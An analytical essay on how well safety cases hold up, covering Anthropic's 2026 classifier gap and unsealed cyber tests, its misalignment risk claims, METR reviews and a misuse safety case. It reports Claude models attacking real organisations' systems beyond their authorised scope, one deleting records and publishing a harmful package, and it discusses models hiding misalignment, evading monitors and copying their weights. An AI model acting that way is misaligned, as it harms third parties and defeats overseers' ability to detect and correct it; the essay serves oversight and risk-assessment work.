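In 2026 Anthropic disclosed two gaps in its safeguards. For eleven months its classifiers against biological weapons had not run on part of its traffic, and some test environments it believed were sealed had working internet connections. Readers of a published security standard can see which attackers it leaves out, but nobody could have found these gaps in Anthropic's earlier reports, because the company had not known about them.

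### What the February rating relied on

Anthropic had found that Claude Opus 4.6 knew a great deal about biology and chemistry. The company's February rating of "very low but not negligible" for the risk from small groups with known weapons therefore had to depend largely on the protections around the model. These included the classifiers, fixes for known jailbreaks, manual vetting of users exempt from the classifiers, and controls to prevent theft of the weights.

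Anthropic assessed the classifiers through bug bounties and other red-teaming. Such tests measure how often an attacker beats a classifier that is running. An assessor also needs to know how often an attacker meets no classifier at all:

chance of getting through = chance that it is off + chance that it is on × chance of beating it

Suppose an attacker beats a running classifier 1 time in 100, and 1 attacker in 50 uses a route where the classifier is off. The chance of getting through is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 0.03, which is three times the red-teaming figure of 0.01. Even a perfect classifier would remove only a third of that total, because it would still be off on that route.

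The 1 in 50 here is a share of attackers, which can differ greatly from the share of traffic. A company whose classifiers cover 99.9% of its exchanges could still be open to most attackers if they use the remaining 0.1%.

### Eleven months without the classifiers

AI developers pay people to talk to their models and judge the answers, and use the results in training. Anthropic gets much of this feedback from contractors who work for outside vendors. Its first models protected by classifiers came out in May 2025. But according to The Next Web, which drew on Anthropic's August risk report, every exchange on the contractors' feedback platforms bypassed the classifiers until April 2026.

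About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,700 each. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of only rating a fixed set of answers. Their requests carried a flag that Anthropic had intended only for internal use and that turned off the blocking.

The same mistake undercut another protection on the February list. The contractors were in practice exempt from the classifiers, but Anthropic had left vetting them to the vendors. Many vendors had no screening that could have stopped even the small-scale attackers in the February scenario. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for instance as a red-teamer.

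Anthropic had presented the February report as an assessment of its activities as a whole, including models it ran only internally. It now says that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The estimate therefore left out the contractors, though no one had argued that they were harmless.

A list of everyone who could send requests to the models might have prevented this. It would have included 50,000 contractors, and the assessor could then have asked which safeguards their requests passed through.

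### Why the records showed nothing

The flag also switched off logging. In Anthropic's words, the traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". The raw conversations still existed, but the people who look for misuse were not alerted to them.

A reviewer who checked the classifiers' records during those months would have found no dangerous requests from contractors. As with the burglar alarm with a cut wire, the reviewer could not have told from that clean record alone whether the safeguard was working.

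Yet the absence of blocks was much stronger evidence of a fault than a burglar alarm's silence would be, because red-teamers on the platforms were deliberately asking dangerous questions. Anthropic's later review found 378 high-risk transcripts from these exercises, or about 34 a month. If they were spread evenly and working classifiers would have blocked only one in ten, a month without any blocks would have had a probability of about 3%, and eleven such months in a row would have been practically impossible. Anyone who compared the expected number of blocks with the recorded number would soon have suspected a fault.

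A planted test would have been even simpler. Engineers can send a harmless request that is certain to trigger the classifier and check that it does, but they have to send it by every route that real users take. A test through the public product would have succeeded throughout the eleven months, much as the switch at Buncefield passed its periodic tests and was useless afterwards.

### What the later review found

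Once Anthropic knew about the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during the affected period and flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the transcripts | Marked as high risk | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
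| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few conversations contained information with both peaceful and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The review was thorough for ordinary contractors but thin for red-teamers, even though Anthropic had named red-teaming as a likely route for an attacker. A malicious red-teamer could have asked dangerous questions without standing out. If one of the 378 red-teaming transcripts came from such a person, a random sample of 30 would have included it only about 8% of the time. If five did, the sample would have included at least one about 34% of the time. Anthropic had just searched 133 million exchanges, so reading the other 348 transcripts would have added little work.

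Short conversations are only partly reassuring. thezvi agrees with Anthropic that sustained help from a model probably raises the risk more than a single exchange, but points out that an attacker may be stuck at one step, in which case one good answer could be enough. That objection matters most for skilled attackers, because a beginner who lacks most of the necessary skills would need help many times.

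Most likely nobody used the gap to work on a weapon. But very few people want to build one, so this would have been likely even if Anthropic had had no safeguards at all. It is therefore weak evidence of how well the company was protected.

Anthropic raised its risk rating for February from "very low" to "low". This was right even though Anthropic had found no harm, because a risk rating describes what could have happened under the conditions at the time, and those were worse than the assessors had thought. Readers can't tell how large the correction is because, as thezvi notes, the labels have no strict definitions.

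The company also concluded that there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". In the formula from Ord and colleagues, this raises the probability that the safety argument is flawed. thezvi thinks this is the right thing to worry about and quotes another example from the August report, in which filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of the training data were misconfigured and nobody noticed for several generations of models.

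### The contractors with a key to Mythos Preview

The contractors who obtained a key to the unreleased Mythos Preview model in April 2026 also faced no blocking classifiers for biology, so control over the keys was the main barrier.

According to The Next Web, Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip, after the route had been open for several weeks. An assessor who takes credit for the company's 90-minute response therefore has to add the time it took to discover the problem. Mythos Preview was exposed for about two weeks, more than 200 times as long as the response took.

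This time Anthropic had logs to check and concluded that the risk was low. thezvi agrees that the contractors are unlikely to have used the model for biological weapons, and would worry far more that someone had used its answers to train a competing model.

### Test environments that were not sealed

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills by asking them to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. For these tests, the company turns off the classifiers and monitoring that normally prevent misuse, to find out what the models can do without them. The models keep their safety training. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that testing this way is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

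Suppose the isolation from the internet fails in 1 exercise in 100, and the classifiers would miss 1 attack in 20. If the two failures are independent, removing the classifiers raises the chance that an attack gets out from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 100. A developer can justify removing them by checking the isolation so carefully that it almost never fails.

Here the checks were inadequate. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises, some of the machines had working internet access. In those environments the isolation was missing every time, whereas in the example it fails only occasionally.

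During four of the exercises, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In one, a model downloaded user data and deleted records. In another, a model put a harmful software package on a public website, and 15 real systems installed it during the roughly one hour it was available.

Anthropic later admitted, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had depended mostly on one layer of protection, which was setting up each test environment correctly. The mistaken belief that the environments were sealed also weakened other layers. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, which made it easier for them to mistake a real company's website for part of the exercise. The instructions also set no limits on where a model could look for the hidden information. Anthropic watched only some high-risk tests live, while for most it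 ran automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards. An assessor who counted the isolation, the model's own restraint and the monitoring as independent safeguards would have overestimated the protection, because one false assumption had weakened all three.

### How long the incidents went unnoticed

The earliest of the three incidents took place in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find any of them until late July. It looked only because OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began reviewing its own transcripts and stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July, and identified the three incidents the next day. It managed to reach two of the three organisations affected, and neither had noticed anything.

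| Search | Transcripts covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July | 141,006 evaluation runs | Three incidents, the earliest from April |
| August | A group that the July search had missed | A fourth incident, from January |
| Announced in September | About 481 million, including training and many tests unrelated to hacking | The same four, and no others as severe |

The speed of the July search shows that the evidence had been available for months. But the search was incomplete, because the AI agents Anthropic used to find the relevant transcripts missed some from exercises that also had internet access. Staff found these only while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluation group that Anthropic had asked to investigate. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar in the US House of Representatives asked whether the company could now affirm that the three incidents were the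 only ones, but there had been others.

The largest search first picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging but only weak evidence that it would catch others. A search that misses one incident in five would still find all four about 41% of the time. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the search, so an unfamiliar kind of incident would be easier to miss.

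Six of the 141,006 runs in the July search led to unauthorised access, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, a safeguard used once a day would fail once in 64 years, but developers run these exercises by the thousand, so even a very small failure rate per run can produce several incidents a year. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from very low to low, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

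### Would a sealed network have been enough?

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. It argued that the models had attacked real systems because they mistook those systems for part of a simulation. It was somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models, an internal research model, stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

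Anthropic had changed its view by September. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through the original transcript, changed the evidence it saw and observed what it did next. Clearer signs that the systems were real made little difference to what Claude Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a target it recognised as real, but it did so significantly less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

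The research model's decision to stop turned out to be weak evidence of restraint. When researchers reran the exercise from various points, the model continued its attack in most cases, so the original outcome may have been luck. An assessor who had taken credit for the model's restraint in July would have relied on a single run.

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a related incident that involved no misconfiguration. During one of its cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. The model was running without its cyber safeguards, as in Anthropic's evaluations, but the institute had given it internet access on purpose.

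A correctly sealed network would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, as the company says, but a test that needs the internet can't use one. In such a test, the assessor has to rely on clear limits, live supervision and the model's own behaviour, and needs separate evidence for each. The institute knew that the connection was open and could plan for it, whereas Anthropic's assessors took credit for a barrier that did not exist and so had no reason to add other safeguards.

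### What changed afterwards

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and resumed them under new rules, which it also applies to its own tests. Evaluators should seal the test environment by default and check that it is sealed before every evaluation. They should also let the model try to escape under close human supervision, ideally with a second sealed environment around the first.

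Other rules address how the exercises themselves encouraged trouble. Evaluators should confirm that an exercise has a solution, because a model that can't reach its intended target often looks for another one. They should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement like "You do not have internet access" becomes false if someone has left a connection open.

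For its own tests, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. If an outside test of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic will first work with the evaluator to check whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes outside its assigned scope.

These changes replace a single trusted barrier with several that people can test separately. Anthropic checked whether they would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors reliably detect such behaviour, and the cyber classifiers on the publicly available Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents. Detecting this behaviour is a minimum standard for the live monitors, since Anthropic built them after it knew about the incidents.

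Another new monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the incident with Mythos 5. The reasoning described the environment as a simulation so persuasively that the monitor concluded no real harm was occurring. This failure is threat-dependent because the monitor works worst when a model has produced a convincing excuse for its actions, which is also when an attack on a real system is most likely to continue.

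Anthropic's follow-up checks also found faulty isolation in its own recent evaluations, not only at one outside firm. Models had made use of several misconfigured test environments, although none of these cases led to a break-in elsewhere. The August risk report nevertheless lists the isolation of training and evaluations among Anthropic's measures that block harmful actions. According to thezvi, the company acknowledges there that the environments might be misconfigured. An assessor would still need a failure rate to decide how much credit the isolation deserves.

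Both the missing classifiers and the open connections occurred where an outside firm did part of Anthropic's work. In April 2026 the company had begun a major security effort. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set its own computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic says the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Even if a company applies a control to its own computers, a safety case can take credit for that control on a partner's computers only after someone has checked that the partner applies it too.

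Those checks are still necessary with newer models. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Anthropic cautions that behaviour in a simulation may not carry over to real systems. But if the 30% rate held in a badly designed exercise with an open connection, and each run were independent, ten runs would produce at least one harmful action about 97% of the time. The newer models' lower rate would make a single run considerably safer, but it would hardly reduce the chance of a harmful action over the hundreds or thousands of runs in a typical evaluation.

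## Anthropic's estimate of misalignment risk in 2026

Misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers would reject, may be harder to find than a missing classifier or an open connection, because a capable model might behave well whenever it expects someone to check. In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment as low. It supported that rating with eight claims, several of which depend on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they do.

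### How Anthropic divides the risk

The estimate covers Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable model which Anthropic does not plan to release, according to Axios. It concerns the risk that a model uses its access inside an organisation to make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight pathways by which this could happen. A model could do deliberately poor work on safety research, or sabotage particular projects. It could help its successors by planting back doors in code or by poisoning their training data. It could copy its own weights to outside computers, or keep running unnoticed on Anthropic's. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

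Anthropic counts a computation inside a model as misaligned if it could affect the output and if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the company's published principles for Claude. Honest mistakes and sloppy code don't count. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs at thezvi, thinks this definition leaves out too much, because the failures at OpenAI that led to the Hugging Face break-in mostly did incidental harm.

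Anthropic then sorts misalignment into three kinds. It is known if the company has reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment is pervasive if it would appear across a broad range of inputs, and context-dependent if it needs conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. For each kind, the risk is a product of three factors:

risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm left unmitigated

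Adding the three products gives the risk from misalignment that arises by itself and acts through the eight pathways. Mowshowitz calls this an accounting identity, true by definition but of doubtful use because nobody knows how to measure the factors. It still shows what each claim has to establish.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm if it exists | Share left unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
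| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No separate claim | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low when combined with harm (Claim 4) | Low when combined with probability (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

Claim 1 is missing from the table because it supplies no factor directly. Claims 7 and 8 are missing because they concern risks outside the sum.

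### The eight claims

**Claim 1: the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.** Anthropic uses this term for the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it uses to evaluate models and limit their harm. Its evidence is that the models do badly when tests ask them to reason without writing the reasoning down, leave things out of their written reasoning, or disguise their actions.

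A model with strong covert capabilities could do badly in such tests on purpose, so the evidence partly assumes what it should prove, as in circular credit. Mowshowitz raises this problem but still thinks the claim is probably true for now, and finds some of Anthropic's other evidence reassuring. Results from older models also help, because if models get better at hiding gradually, a long run of poor scores from weaker models suggests that the newest one isn't far ahead. But Anthropic lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its argument.

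**Claim 2: the expected harm from known misalignment is low.** The probability here is close to 1, so the low estimate has to come from the other two factors. Anthropic accepts that its models misbehave, but it thinks they do so while trying to complete the assigned task, and it has seen no sign of hidden aims. It made this claim before it had reviewed the transcripts from the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) later reported unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. This evidence is relevant to the claim but doesn't refute it, because the claim is about catastrophes.

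Anthropic gives four arguments for Claim 3, that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It trained earlier models in similar ways and found no such misalignment in them. When its researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the results were easy to notice. Training is somewhat unlikely to have made the current models misaligned in this way. The alignment assessment, which tests how a model behaves, would probably have revealed the problem.

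Anthropic rates the conclusion of each argument as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and reaches "very unlikely" by combining them. That step is sound if the arguments can fail separately, but a model that was good at hiding misalignment would undercut all three. The record of earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed a problem in them. The deliberate experiments help only if natural misalignment would be as easy to detect, and Anthropic says it is less confident of this since the Hugging Face break-in. The alignment assessment helps only if a model can't fake good behaviour during it.

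The definition also makes Claim 3 easier to defend. A model that misbehaved only when confident nobody was testing it could misbehave in most of its real work, yet this would count as context-dependent under Anthropic's terms. Readers therefore learn little from Claim 3 about the kind of misalignment that tests are least likely to find.

**Claim 4 is that the expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment is low.** Anthropic is less confident in this claim than in Claim 3. Its arguments are similar but weaker, because testers can more easily miss behaviour that appears only under narrow conditions. Anthropic also argues that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models aren't capable enough. This argument is valuable because it would hold even if the tests had missed something. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true but weakly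 supported, since Anthropic mostly appeals to its own experience.

**Claim 5: Anthropic would probably mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment.** For most harms that people could still reverse, the argument is that the model would have to make many attempts, many of these would happen where Anthropic is watching, and Anthropic would notice at least one and then stop the rest.

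The chain of claims is strong if the chance of noticing each attempt is reasonably high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes 50 attempts and Anthropic has an independent 5% chance of noticing each. Anthropic would then notice at least one about 92% of the time. If the model hides so well that the chance per attempt is 0.1%, Anthropic would notice at least one only about 5% of the time. Claim 5 therefore depends on Claim 1 as much as Claim 3 does.

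A model may need to copy its weights to outside computers only once, so Anthropic argues separately that it would probably catch and contain such an escape. Mowshowitz is unconvinced and sees no reason to presume the harm would be limited if Model 2 got out. Anthropic claims only that mitigation is somewhat likely when outside customers use its models, but it also thinks a catastrophe is less likely to start from that use.

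Claim 6 is that Anthropic would be somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. Anthropic takes less credit for mitigation here than anywhere else in the argument, and it relies on this claim less than on Claim 3's conclusion that such misalignment probably doesn't exist.

**Claim 7** is that the threat modelling is sufficient, which Anthropic uses to justify leaving every pathway beyond the eight out of the sum. Its reason is essentially that it searched carefully and found these eight. Mowshowitz replies that a developer who lists eight dangers and prepares for each has learned little about a ninth. The eight would be a representative sample of future problems only if the company had not already worked out how to handle them. Plant operators have the same problem when they base their list of threats on their list of safeguards.

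**Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low**, for instance from someone poisoning the training data. Anthropic argues that this would be hard to do undetected and that few people would want to cause a catastrophe, so it analyzes in detail only misalignment that arises by itself. Mowshowitz points out that a person could plant a flaw for some limited purpose and do far more damage than intended.

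### What changes if Claim 1 is false

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on Claim 1. Before testing a model, a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that it has severe hidden misalignment. The tests find nothing, which is 11 times as likely if the model is sound as if it is misaligned, so the chance falls to 1%. If the model is misaligned, the safeguards will prevent all but 10% of the harm. The expected loss is therefore 1% × 10% = 0.1% of a full catastrophe.

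Suppose the model has strong covert capabilities. It would pass the tests whether or not it was misaligned, so the clean result is no evidence of alignment, and the probability of misalignment goes back up to 10%. The same capabilities let it evade the safeguards, which now leave 90% of the harm unmitigated. The product is 9%, which is 90 times as high as before.

The developer thinks there is a 5% chance that Claim 1 is false. The total is then 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 9%, or about 0.55%. More than four fifths of it comes from the case where Claim 1 is false.

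| What the failure of Claim 1 changes | Product if Claim 1 is false | Total with a 5% chance that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Only the probability of misalignment | 1% | 0.145% |
| Only the share left unmitigated | 0.9% | 0.14% |
| Both | 9% | 0.545% |

Either change alone would raise the total by less than half. Together they multiply it by more than five.

An assessor who allows for doubt in one factor at a time can miss most of this effect. Averaged over both cases, the probability of misalignment is 1.45% and the share of harm left unmitigated is 14%, which multiply to only about 0.2%. This result is too low because the 14% averages over sound models as well as misaligned ones. A disproportionate number of the misaligned models that pass the tests are good at hiding, and for misaligned models as a whole the safeguards leave about 38% of the harm. Similarly,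 a fire pump's ordinary failure rate is misleading after an earthquake.

In this example, the main case would contribute most of the total only if the developer were about 99% sure of Claim 1. Anthropic calls strong covert capabilities "unlikely", which most readers would take to allow for much more than a 1% chance.

The example arguably makes Claim 1 fail too completely. A model might fool only some tests, or pass them all but still be stopped by some safeguard. If the failure raised the probability only to 3% and the unmitigated share to 40%, the total would be about 0.16%, roughly one and a half times the original figure. But the example also holds harm constant. A model that could hide its work would probably also get further with a complicated plan, which would weaken Claim 4's argument from limited capability. These figures don't establish how high Anthropic's risk is, but they show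 that estimating the risk if Claim 1 is false may matter more than refining the estimate if it is true.

### Mitigating harm from a problem nobody has found

Mowshowitz rejects Claim 6 because he thinks Anthropic is unlikely to have mitigated any pervasive misalignment it failed to detect.

The invented example supports this. Someone who learned that the model was misaligned despite its clean tests would have to raise the chance that Claim 1 is false from 5% to about a third. An assessor judging the safeguards for Claim 6 has to assume that the company's tests have already failed, and that failure makes a general weakness in its oversight much more likely.

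Some safeguards work even if nobody suspects the model. For example, Anthropic's limit on how fast data can leave its sensitive systems would slow down a model that was copying its weights. The company might also notice in daily use what it had missed in testing. Mowshowitz grants that "somewhat likely" is a weak claim. But Anthropic makes no separate claim about how much harm pervasive misalignment would do. So if Claim 6 deserves little credit, the low risk estimate for this kind of misalignment depends almost entirely on Claim 3, and most of the arguments for Claim 3 depend on Claim 1.

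### The report's own hedges

Anthropic acknowledges much of this. Its four stated limitations include that models might have stronger covert capabilities and recognise tests more often than it believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The company also says that if Claim 1 is false, many of its other claims fail.

Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic concedes versions of several objections in the report but leaves its conclusions unchanged. That is a little harsh, because Anthropic said its arguments probably still supported "very low" but rated the risk "low" because its uncertainty had grown. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic rates engineered misalignment alone as a low risk in Claim 8, and is right that the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts. Mowshowitz agrees that the rating should be at least "low" and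 leans towards "medium".

Readers also can't tell how much of a single step up for uncertainty comes from doubt about Claim 1. With a separate rating for the case where the claim is false, they could weight that case by their own probability.

The report includes Claude's review of the alignment assessment. According to Mowshowitz, Claude raised the concern that a developer who knows what the assessment's tests measure may end up training models to do well on them. Such criticism is useful whoever makes it, but Claude's approval would be much less useful, because a misaligned model that was good at hiding its misalignment would also approve.

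### The same dependence in earlier reports

Anthropic published its first report of this kind in October 2025, as practice for requirements it expected to set for itself later. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the models then in use would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe through misaligned actions. In the full text, Anthropic (2025) was moderately confident that Claude Opus 4 had no dangerous goals and that it couldn't reliably carry out sabotage undetected, but did not consider these points sufficient on their own.

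That caution was right, because the two points aren't independent. Much of the evidence about a model's goals comes from watching what it does, and that evidence is weaker if the model can hide. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic also applied its conclusion to future models within a specified scope. A conclusion can be extended to new models only while they are no better at hiding than the models originally assessed.

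Anthropic's February 2026 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 gave this dependence its own heading, Claim 3, which covers the model's "inability to undermine the alignment assessment". According to the full review by METR (2026), the report used four general claims as evidence against all eight pathways. This avoids repetition, but an error in one general claim makes all eight risk estimates too low.

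In its summary of that review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but found several supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments. It disagreed most about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. It thought evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, might have weakened the results. METR also knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested that it might have missed more. It recommended deeper study of evaluation awareness and disguised misaligned reasoning.

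METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This evidence is useful because it comes from outside Anthropic's tests. But a few weeks without an incident are much stronger evidence against conspicuous harm than against a back door in code, which could sit unused for months. Model 2, the most capable model in the August estimate, will never have a record of public use if Anthropic keeps it internal.

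By April 2026 Anthropic was preparing to give some organisations access to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. In its risk update on that model, Anthropic (2026) judged that the model could not deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence about it. The August report relies on the same premise but puts it first and states what would follow if it were wrong, which makes the premise easier to challenge.

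### METR's review of the August estimate

On 20 October, METR published its view of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk had been low as of July, but their main reason, unlike Anthropic's, was the models' limited capabilities. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of what it would take to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

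The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight. They saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text.

Two assessors can agree on a risk rating while disagreeing about nearly all the estimates behind it. In the invented example, the developer reached 0.1% from a 1% chance of misalignment and safeguards that left 10% of the harm. A sceptic might put the chance of misalignment at 10% and the harm left by safeguards at 90%, but believe the model could do only a hundredth of the damage the developer assumed, which gives 0.09%. METR's reasoning is similar to the sceptic's, though these are not its numbers, and its rating depends mostly on how much damage it thinks the model could do.

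The difference matters for the next model. If that model can do ten times as much damage, the sceptic's estimate rises to 0.9% even though no safeguard has become worse. A developer who agrees with METR's reasons therefore can't reuse the low rating for a more capable model without new evidence about misalignment or mitigation.

The August report already showed capabilities rising. Anthropic asked its models to find the root cause of problems that its own staff had once solved, leaving out those that Mythos Preview could already handle reliably. According to Mowshowitz, Mythos 5 succeeded on 50.3% and Model 2 on 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. The test measures research skill rather than the ability to cause a catastrophe, but several of the eight pathways involve AI research, so a model that is better at it has more opportunity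 to do harm there.

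## A worked safety case that measures how far misuse safeguards help

Readers can't tell from Anthropic's ratings of "low" and "very low" how much the risk rises when a safeguard turns out weaker than expected. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe a way to work this out in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, which they wrote with the UK AI Security Institute. The developer in their example is hypothetical, so the paper shows how to build such an argument but has no results for a real model.

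The developer has an AI assistant that, without safeguards, could help someone cause large-scale harm, for instance by making a dangerous pathogen. The developer therefore has to show that safeguards keep the expected harm from the assistant below a numerical threshold, rather than argue that the assistant is too weak to give such help.

The case covers novices, who have little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Only efforts of more than two weeks count as attempts. The developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, uses classifiers to screen requests and answers, checks users' identities and bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests. It also pays people who report jailbreaks, and it updates the assistant and the classifiers every 24 hours to block newly discovered ones.

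### Measuring the effort of getting past the safeguards

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps an attacker would need help with. They keep the requests from the team that builds the safeguards, so nobody can tune the safeguards to the test. Red-teamers then try to get useful answers to the requests. Each answer receives a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the answer from an assistant without safeguards. The result for each red-teamer is a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent.

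The developer tests account bans separately, because red-teamers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer doesn't ban red-teamers but tells them when they would have been banned and adds time to their score. A second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts allow for illegal methods that the team can't try.

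For example, suppose a red-teamer needs 10 days to get 20 answers and would have lost four accounts. If replacing an account takes 3 days, the developer records 22 days. It then combines the curves from all the red-teamers and extrapolates them to estimate the evasion time for any number of requests.

### Turning effort into expected harm

The "uplift model" converts this effort into risk. Its basic equation is

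R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The developer calculates R with no assistant and again with the safeguarded assistant, then compares the difference, called the uplift, with the threshold.

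Safeguards lower the risk by slowing attackers down:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

An attacker who makes Q requests a day to an unguarded assistant needs r/Q days to make r requests. E(r) is the extra time the attacker spends evading safeguards. If 60 requests would take 30 days without safeguards and evasion takes another 60 days, the attacker needs 90 days to reach the chance of success they would have had after 30 days with an unguarded assistant.

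The next table applies the model to ten hypothetical attackers a year. The safeguards triple the time every step takes, and an attacker has no chance of success after only ten days with an unguarded assistant.

| How long attackers keep trying | Attackers per year | Chance of success without the assistant | With the unguarded assistant | With the safeguarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
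| 3 months | 3 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 9 months | 1 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.0013 | 0.041 | 0.008 |

Without safeguards, the assistant would add about 0.04 successes a year, or one every 25 years. With them, it would add 0.0067 a year, or one about every 150 years. If the threshold were 0.01 a year, the developer could release the assistant only with its safeguards.

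More than 60% of the remaining successes come from the one attacker who persists for nine months, so the estimate depends heavily on how many very patient attackers there are. The developer gets that number from a survey of experts, and the chances of success from experts and tests of the model's capabilities. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should measure harmful uplift in studies with people, comparing what users can do with a model to what they can do with conventional tools. Such studies could improve the estimates of p(t), but they can't show how long a real attacker would persist.

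### Rechecking the estimate after release

The developer tests the safeguards before release and keeps testing them as long as people can use the assistant. If the estimate is heading for the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

To check whether a one-month response is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes every safeguard useless. The risk rises gradually because attackers still need time to use the answers. In the published run, the risk passes the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears, so a developer that starts its one-month response immediately would finish two months before then. They call the month arbitrary, and the three months depend on example settings, so neither figure is an estimate for a real assistant.

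The method's risk estimate accounts for the safeguards failing, much as the US blackout rule required nuclear plants to plan for a loss of power of a stated length. The credit given to the safeguards is also measured, and it can fall. If red-teamers find a faster way to bypass the safeguards, E(r) shrinks and the estimated risk rises, even if nobody has yet misused the assistant.

### Would real attackers do better than the red team?

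A weak red team would make the safeguards look stronger than they are, so the developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case hires contractors with a record of evading safeguards, pays them bonuses for success and drops the poorest performers. It bars them from owning shares in the company, because shares could give them a reason to let a release go ahead. It also allows them to start with the easiest requests, whereas a real attacker needs answers to particular questions in a particular order.

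These conditions probably make the red team better than a typical novice working alone. But novices can use jailbreaks that experts have found. In the paper, red-teamers can therefore search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as an attacker could. The developer also buys jailbreaks if the price falls to what a novice might pay.

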